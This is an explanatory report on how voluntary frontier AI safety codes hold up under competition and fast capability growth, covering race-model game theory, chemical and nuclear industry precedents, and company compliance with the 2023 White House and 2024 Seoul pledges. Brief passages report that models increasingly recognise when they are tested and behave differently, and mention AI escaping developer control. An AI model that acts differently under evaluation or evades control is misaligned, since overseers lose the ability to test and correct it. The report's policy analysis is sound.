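# How voluntary frontier AI safety codes fare under rapid capability growth and international competition

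## What the codes are and the two pressures on them

Frontier AI safety codes are written promises from the companies that build the most capable AI systems about how they will find and limit those systems' dangers. The earliest date from 2023. Some are joint pledges made with governments, some are a single company's own policies, and a few are now backed by law. Most focus on rare and severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside their developers' control. Binding rules remain scarce, so much of the protection against these harms depends on whether companies keep their promises when doing so hurts their business.

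### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) allows for that level changing with the technology by defining the frontier by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for computing power. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), usually shortened to SB 53, instead defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a "large" one must also have yearly revenue above $500 million. A fixed threshold is easier to check but becomes outdated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can now raise a model's capability by using more computing power when it answers, which a threshold for training does not capture. The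 capability definition works better for comparing cases across countries.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before going on." Karnofsky explained the reasoning at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He helped develop the idea and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

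Suppose a company tests each new model on ten well-defended practice networks. It promises that if a model can break into three of them without human help, it will sell access only to customers it has vetted and will keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in storage that criminal hackers could not plausibly reach. Three networks out of ten is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the commitment takes effect. The vetting and the storage are the safeguards. If a model breaks into three networks before the storage is ready, the company has to wait, which costs it money. A careful company would start building the storage when a model breaks into two networks, because tests can miss abilities that better prompting or extra tools would bring out.

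The company also chooses what has to wait. It may hold back only the public release, or it may also stop training and internal deployment. Internal deployment means using a model for the company's own work, including AI research, before or without public release. A promise that covers only release still lets the company use the model internally.

### Four steps of bindingness

A voluntary code is a set of safety promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. A lightly binding code is also either optional or written by the company, but a law backs it with reporting duties, fines or an easier way to prove compliance. Each kind has a weaker and a stronger form, making a four-step scale.

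Public pledges are the weakest kind of code. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies choose the thresholds, and nobody has the power to penalize a company that ignores them.

A company's own framework is usually more specific than a pledge, but the company alone interprets and amends it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years, though frequent revision is not necessarily a fault. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes using a framework to learn how to manage risk from using it to state commitments that regulators, investors and the public can check. Flexible wording suits the first use because the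 science is immature, but it hinders the second because it leaves outsiders little to check.

Some codes are optional but backed by a law, such as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs it gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act. A company that declines must still obey the Act and show its compliance by other means. The advantage of signing is limited, because following the code does not earn a company a formal presumption of conformity with the Act, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

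The most binding arrangement is a law that enforces what a company has published. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company still sets its own thresholds, and it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

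A code can be more binding without being stricter. Anthropic keeps two documents: the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 and other rules. A company that divides its commitments this way can put the ones it is most confident of keeping in the document enforced by fines, and leave the ambitious ones in the voluntary document, where breaking them has lighter consequences.

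### How a promise without penalties can constrain a company

Reputation is the most obvious route. Journalists and researchers can catch a company breaking a promise only if it made one. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggests that many companies that had protested against the European code signed it to protect their reputations and because they feared non-compliance. This is evidence only about why companies join a code, and a company can join for its reputation and then do the minimum. Reputation also matters to investors. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares, the risks it disclosed included the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

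Employees see things that outsiders do not, and a written policy gives them a fixed standard to hold managers to. Anthropic runs an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its scaling policy, and in February 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These failures were small, and a company that reports its own failures can choose which ones to disclose. SB 53 now protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

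Financial pressure can favor either keeping a safety code or weakening it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. One is that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, leading to accidents, government intervention and reputational harm. Investors who take that risk seriously have a reason to want the company to keep its code. But Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes the opposite case, in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot and analysts decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe. Large customers could in principle require safeguards before buying, but they have most reason to do so for harms that would affect them, and Bengio and colleagues note that many of the harms from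 AI fall on third parties.

Companies can also be liable for false statements about their commitments. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that that year's pledges had no enforcement terms, but that a company that broke them might still face action by the agency. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, is more confident that the agency can enforce the pledges, though it concedes that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave wiggle room. The agency's focus in AI has since shifted. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) examines its July 2026 proposal to treat as deceptive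 any steering of an AI system's outputs against consumers' reasonable expectations, which concerns how a product behaves more than whether its maker ran the promised tests. California's SB 53 applies more directly to safety codes because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. All of these rules penalize companies whose conduct doesn't match their statements, so a company can reduce its legal risk either by behaving better or by promising less.

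The slowest route is turning the codes into law. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that once companies work out how to meet a voluntary goal, their method becomes industry best practice, which courts can then use as a standard in negligence suits. If too few companies follow it, legislators can make it compulsory. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* makes a similar point about regulators and courts, though BBB runs self-regulation programs and has an interest in their success.

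California followed this path with SB 53. Its legislators noted that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, found the reporting inconsistent, and made it mandatory. In September 2024, Karnofsky had expected formal standards and outside audits to develop first, with regulation possible after perhaps two years. California acted after about one year, before a mature common standard existed, so it enforces each company's own framework.

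### Competition and rapid growth

The first pressure is competition. Any delay for testing shrinks a company's lead over the next developer, whether measured in capability or in months. Bengio and colleagues write that cautious companies risk losing market share to less cautious rivals, and that countries may hesitate to slow their own developers if they think others will not do the same. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow.

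A company can halt training or release while its rivals carry on (a unilateral pause), or the whole frontier can slow down together, by agreement or by law (pacing). Because a company that pauses alone might fall behind and lose its influence over the technology, some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which changes the company's duties according to what rival developers do. Karnofsky defended an early form, an "escape clause" that lets a company drop its commitments if a developer who ignores them is close to building something more capable. But such a clause means that the least careful developer near the front can release all the others from their promises.

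Competition can also support a code. If companies may sell powerful models only with strong safeguards, they have a reason to compete on safeguards, which Karnofsky called a possible "race to the top." This depends on almost everyone near the frontier accepting the same condition. He did not expect voluntary promises alone to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities.

The second pressure, rapid capability growth, would affect a company even if it had no rivals. Capabilities improve faster than people can design tests, review the results and build safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that models improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. They also report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research,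 but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. In 2024 the company had lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work, but the faster models improve, the more they can change within that interval.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little human help. If this makes AI better at AI research in turn, it could cause an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI capabilities grow much faster than before.

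Each pressure makes the other worse. Suppose the company with the ten practice networks is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and the secure storage takes two months to build. The company can pause, finish the work and resume with a month of its lead left. If automated AI research triples the speed of both companies but the storage still takes two months, the rival draws level after one month and ends the pause ahead by what used to be three months of progress. The promise has not changed, but the company now loses first place by keeping it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that safeguards do not speed up too. If AI also cut the building time to a third, the company would come out of its pause with the same margin as before. Software checks might speed up that much, but construction, trials with human subjects and negotiations between governments probably would not.

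Competition also gives companies a reason to build AI that improves AI, which speeds up capability growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share filing to mean that such AI is its core business plan, that it expects to lose to its rivals without it, and that it will not limit its pace alone.

### Three tests

The answers to three questions show whether a code held under these pressures. The first is whether the code made a company do something expensive that it would otherwise have avoided. Companies can easily keep promises to do what they already wanted to do, so the evidence has to be a delayed release, a halted training run or another large expense. Cases are often mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological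 weapons. The safeguards cost something, but the companies still sold the models, and fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might have led them to add the safeguards without any code.

The second test is whether the code still binds the developer after a competitor releases a stronger model, a competitor retreats from its own promises, or a foreign developer catches up. The wording alone can't settle this, because when a competitor clause takes effect, the duty disappears even though the text is unchanged. A code that no rival has yet put under strain has not been tested in this way.

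The last is whether the code could act fast enough. Testing a model, reviewing the result and putting a safeguard or penalty in place must take less time than capabilities take to move past the point where those steps would help. Under SB 53, for instance, a developer has 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and must review its framework once a year. A yearly review is reasonable if models change slowly, but if AI systems come to do most AI research, several generations of models could arrive between one review and the next.

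## What race models predict about voluntary codes

A developer deciding whether to keep a burdensome safety promise has to guess what its rivals will do in the meantime. Race models represent this problem as a simplified mathematical game in which developers gain by finishing first and precautions slow them down. Researchers solve the game for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The models are poor at forecasting what a particular company will do, but they help show the conditions under which developers would keep to a voluntary code. The records of two older industries provide a rough check on the models.

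### A race with a safety choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

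A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that expects the winner to take the whole market has a high e even if it doesn't dislike its rivals.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

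s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is D/e, or complete safety if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster. Both teams would be better off if the leader won with complete safety, because the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.2. But if the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and get an expected payoff of nearly 0.8 instead of 0.2. With a smaller lead of D = 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.125, which raises the chance of disaster to 87.5 percent.

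### Adding a code to the model

Armstrong and colleagues did not model safety codes, so the calculations under this heading are this report's own. They use Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs and the same two teams.

| What the code does | Who wins | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|
| No code | Leader | 0.25 |
| Binds only the leader, to 0.4 | Follower | just under 0.2 |
| Binds only the leader, to 0.6 | Follower | just under 0.4 |
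| Binds only the follower, to at least 0.4 | Leader | just under 0.6 |
| Binds both, with a penalty of 0.2 for a breach | Leader | 0.5 |

If a code holds only the leader to a safety level of 0.4, the follower wins with a level of about 0.2. The less capable team then builds the AI, and the chance of disaster rises from 75 to about 80 percent. If the code holds the leader to 0.6 instead, the follower can win at about 0.4, which is safer than having no code. A one-sided promise makes the outcome more dangerous if it is below D/e + D, which is 0.45 here, and safer if it is above that, but the leader loses either way. The leader has little reason to make the stricter promise without a competitor clause, because its own payoff would drop from 0.25 to about 0.08.

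Binding the follower to a minimum safety level works much better than binding the leader. If the follower can't go below 0.4, the leader can raise its own safety to just under 0.6 and still win. So a code may do more good by recruiting the developer in second place than by getting a stronger promise from the leader. But the follower's promise is hard to make credible. With the leader near 0.6, the follower could break its promise and win with a safety level just under 0.4, for more than three times the payoff it gets by keeping the promise.

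A penalty addresses this. Suppose both teams sign a code that sets a minimum safety level, and a team that breaks it loses p, measured on the same scale as the prize. Undercutting is now worth s − D − p to the follower, so the highest minimum the code can sustain rises from D/e to (D + p)/e. That minimum is 0.5 with p = 0.2, and with p = 0.6 the teams can sustain complete safety. Without a penalty, the highest sustainable minimum falls toward zero as the follower catches up, but a penalty of 0.2 still supports a minimum of 0.25.

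The penalty can be a fine or a loss of customers, staff or reputation. Its effect depends on the expected loss, so a penalty of 0.4 that a cheat has an even chance of escaping counts as only 0.2. Small fines have little effect. If the prize is worth $100 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation gives p = 0.00001.

### Enmity, the number of teams and information

Lower enmity always reduces the danger in the 2013 model. If the two teams above cared half as much about losing, the leader could adopt a safety level of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They also find less danger when capability matters more than risk-taking, because a team then gains little by taking fewer precautions.

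More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are more likely to be close in capability. If e = 0.8, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every team knows the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster in the model is 59 percent with two teams and 79 percent with five. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

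Less intuitively, the race can be safer when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is then 38 percent, compared with 59 percent when all capabilities are public. Teams that know they are almost level take almost no precautions, while teams without this information take moderate ones. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance is 63 percent, so full openness can still be better than partial knowledge.

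This is a limited argument against codes that make developers publish what their models can do, because each team in this model makes one choice and cannot react to what it later learns. Openness becomes more useful once rivals can react.

### Models in which rivals respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a full pause to a full race. Society's ability to handle AI safely also advances, but at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the more capable firm's AI exceeds what society can handle safely, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

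If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm stops at some distance above the threshold until safety or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, because each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to hold back. A voluntary code has its best chance in this middle range, because it only has to convince each firm that the other will hold back, without changing anyone's payoffs.

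For restraint to benefit firms, the risk of disaster has to be large compared with the profits they give up. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race, and safety advances at half of racing speed. Pacing then halves their profit growth to 10 percent. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the firms are jointly better off pacing only if the effective risk of disaster is above 10 percent a year. Even above that level, one firm might still gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society.

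Restraint is harder to sustain in this model when progress is hidden, because a firm that can conceal its capabilities until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This partly reverses the 2013 finding about information. Knowing that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners, but a firm can hold back safely if it is able to see a rival break away.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In this model, each of three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. The illustrative scenario covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a worked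 example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

A laboratory that slows down gains time for safety research but lowers its odds of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that bound all three laboratories and maximized their joint payoff, a cut of 0.25 points would justify the month. Such a rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If one laboratory slows to the same level alone, the others reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement from the common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold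 either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

One-sided restraint helps in Gan's model, whereas a moderate promise by the leader backfired in the arithmetic above. The results differ because every laboratory's research is dangerous in Gan's model, so a laboratory that slows down removes some danger whoever wins. In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions count. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for harms that could come from any developer near the frontier, such as a leak of dangerous model weights or an AI that escapes control.

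Gan also finds that promises about safety work lose some of their effect if they don't also limit speed. Raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent makes further research less dangerous, so the laboratories race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. The size of all these effects depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. If a full-speed race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule cuts it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 in the main scenario.

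*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which cutting safety improves a country's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. Suppose the countries are evenly matched and a country that races has a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.5; in a disaster, both get 0. If luck plays a large part (an uncertainty of 0.5 in the model's units), a country gets 0.75 when both pause and about 0.70 if it races while the other pauses. If luck matters less (0.1), racing alone is worth about 0.79, which is more than pausing together, so the pause breaks down. A shared moratorium can therefore serve both countries' interests, but the case for it weakens as racing becomes more likely to secure a win.

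Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which human players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Participants in a stylized game risk much less than a company does, so the result supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It is still consistent with the models' calculation that the follower most needs to be bound.

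### Commitments backed by sanctions

None of these models shows when a group of competitors would do better with a voluntary code than with a law that covers everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) addresses that question with an evolutionary game, in which players tend to copy successful strategies. At each step of a race, a player either takes precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster. A player that skips them may lose all its gains in a disaster.

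The best behavior depends on how likely that disaster is. If skipping precautions makes a player 1.5 times as fast, the players as a group do better by skipping them when the risk is below 33 percent. Above 78 percent, imitation leads players to take precautions without any rules. Between those levels, everyone would be better off if all players took precautions, but without rules most end up skipping them.

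Punishing all unsafe work can solve the dilemma, but if the punishment is effective and places little burden on those who impose it, it also discourages risk-taking when the risk is low and the group would benefit. A regulator who knew the true risk could avoid this by punishing only where necessary, but nobody knows the risk well enough early in a technology's development.

In Han and colleagues' model, pairs of players can promise each other to be safe. The promise counts only if both make it. A player who then breaks it is punished by being slowed down, but a player who refuses to promise is not punished. When the risk is low, players who openly refuse come to dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish those who break it. At higher risks, players who take precautions without promising dominate, so promises add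 little. Voluntary commitments therefore do better than no rules where there is a dilemma, and better than blanket punishment where the risk is low.

Promises backed by punishment work under two conditions. First, players who keep their promises must still skip precautions against anyone who refuses to commit, so that refusing brings no advantage over them. Second, punishment must harm the cheat much more than the punisher. When it harms both equally, some players survive by promising to be safe and then cutting corners. Han and colleagues found broadly similar results when an outside institution did the punishing, although weaker punishment left more unsafe behavior in the dilemma range.

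The comparison with blanket regulation is too favorable to voluntary codes in one respect, because it counts only the players' own gains and losses. A one-in-four chance of disaster can be good for the group because, in the model, nobody outside the race gets hurt. If disasters also harmed the public, letting players refuse would be better than a rule for everyone in a narrower range of cases. The result is most relevant to risks that fall mainly on developers.

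### Two older codes

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a good test of a code with almost no penalties. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and public opinion of the whole industry fell. All members had to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets, as they do under today's AI safety frameworks, and graded their own progress. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

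*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than expected. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. In a stricter test based on companies that joined or left after 1990, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The program therefore had no detectable benefit for its members' emissions, and the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

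The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period, so someone who looked only at members might have credited the code. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the program drew outside critics' attention to companies that had not joined. They also caution that members may have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make members look dirtier at the start. The data do not cover accidents or worker safety, where the program may have done more.

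The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 spill, judged the program more favorably and credited its success to executives' pressure on their peers. Its short account doesn't compare members with companies outside the program, so King and Lenox's evidence is stronger on this point. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

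Nuclear power had a stronger code. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. According to the oil spill commission's 2011 account, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. INPO then met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 out of 5, where 5 was the worst, had to explain it on the spot. The industry's insurer charged well-rated plants lower premiums and expected its customers to remain INPO members.

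INPO has no legal power. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how it works through peer pressure, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues licenses and fines. INPO and the NRC can reinforce each other. From 1984 INPO reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC ordered a shutdown, an industry panel condemned the owner's plan to restart, and several top executives lost their positions.

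According to the oil spill commission, the nuclear industry later had far fewer emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of the 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no outside group for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has sometimes criticized both bodies' inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. INPO's private warnings also sometimes kept safety information from the public. The auditors found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC held back a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

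The contrast fits the prediction about penalties. Chemical companies risked little by neglecting Responsible Care, while a badly run nuclear plant could face higher premiums or a shutdown. But INPO also had other advantages. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and an accident at one plant could ruin business for all. In the 2013 model's terms, enmity was low and the expected penalty was high. Frontier AI developers compete hard and have no regulator with the NRC's record of closing plants, so their codes start out closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. They share the nuclear industry's fear, however, that one company's accident could hurt them all.

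Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant is still a member of INPO, but only one of nine companies in a government pilot program for new reactors has joined INPO's program for suppliers. Some of the others say it is too early to commit or that they may join later, and many have not built anything yet. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chair justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the newcomers stay out, the regulator will be relying on a code that does not cover them.

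### What the models leave out

Most of the models treat safety purely as a cost, but nuclear operators found that careful maintenance also saved money. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. AI developers may take some precautions without a code because customers pay for reliable systems, but this demand gives them little reason to test for rare catastrophic abilities.

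The models also treat each developer as one player with one goal, which leaves out the pressure that employees and investors can put on managers. King and Lenox describe how a code can work without formal sanctions by spreading new norms or useful methods. This failed in Responsible Care, but that doesn't mean it always will, especially in an industry where a small number of researchers can easily move to a rival.

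Another simplification is that players in the open version of the 2013 model know exactly how far apart they are. Real developers have to infer this from public releases, benchmark scores and rumors, and a company that wrongly believes a rival is close behind may cut its safety work needlessly. Penalties are just as uncertain, because a regulator has to detect and prove a breach and may have no power over a follower in another country. This lack of power matters most for the race between the United States and China.

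The most important omission may be changes in the speed of safety progress. Fudenberg and Koh fix this speed in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players racing to build AI that matches human abilities, and treats the rate at which safety research reduces risk as given and equal for both. A code that made developers share safety findings or spend more on safety research could change that rate. So could automated AI research, if it speeds up safety work as well as capability work.

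## The White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul pledges of 2024

If breaking a safety promise carries no penalty, a developer in the race models keeps it only when doing so requires little sacrifice or its closest rival is far behind. The first two joint pledges by AI companies had no penalties of their own, so their record gives some idea of what such promises achieve in practice.

### What the companies promised

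Seven companies made the first set of pledges at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight pledges. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

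The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company behind the frontier could release a new model without taking on any duties. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Both groups of signatories meant to follow the pledges until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the pledges alone.

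None of the eight pledges required a company to hold back a model that did badly in testing. Sixteen companies made that promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced that the companies would follow most of the White House practices. The companies would also set thresholds for intolerable risk, check whether their models crossed them, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. "In the extreme," they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds.

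The text gives companies ways to loosen their commitments, though it contains no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Each company judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and it consults its government on the thresholds only "as appropriate." The companies' approaches to the commitments "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. That clause applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to deploy, so a company could weaken even that promise and argue that it had followed the procedure.

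Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In February 2025, days before the French summit, MLex (2025) reported that the US companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

### How companies scored on the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt. For example, the pledge on risks to society became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Two of the researchers separately scored all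 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about three quarters, and settled the rest with their coauthors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic at 80 percent and Google at 77. Apple came last with four points (13 percent), but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the pledged practices.

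Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none earned all three points. The next lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero on that measure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only these two red-teamed for every type of risk the pledge named. But all sixteen companies published accounts of what their models can do, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers.

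The pledge to label AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92 percent, but that figure is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly received the points by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent, still higher than the result for any other pledge.

These scores measure public disclosure, and a company can keep a promise without publishing proof. Only the pledge on public reporting committed companies to publish anything. The difference between keeping a promise and publishing proof matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defenses could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights with public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

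The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Some pledges made little sense for some signatories, such as companies that mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to secure. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the results cannot show whether the pledges changed their behavior.

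### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledges are easier to check because the companies promised a specific document by a specific date. The table combines the list of signatories with the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
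| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Nine of the original sixteen companies had published a finished framework by the French summit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver had released theirs by the end of 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 followed in the last days before the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft. By December 2025 it had adopted a formal version, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticized it for not specifying what xAI would do if a model crossed a threshold. IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on its devices.

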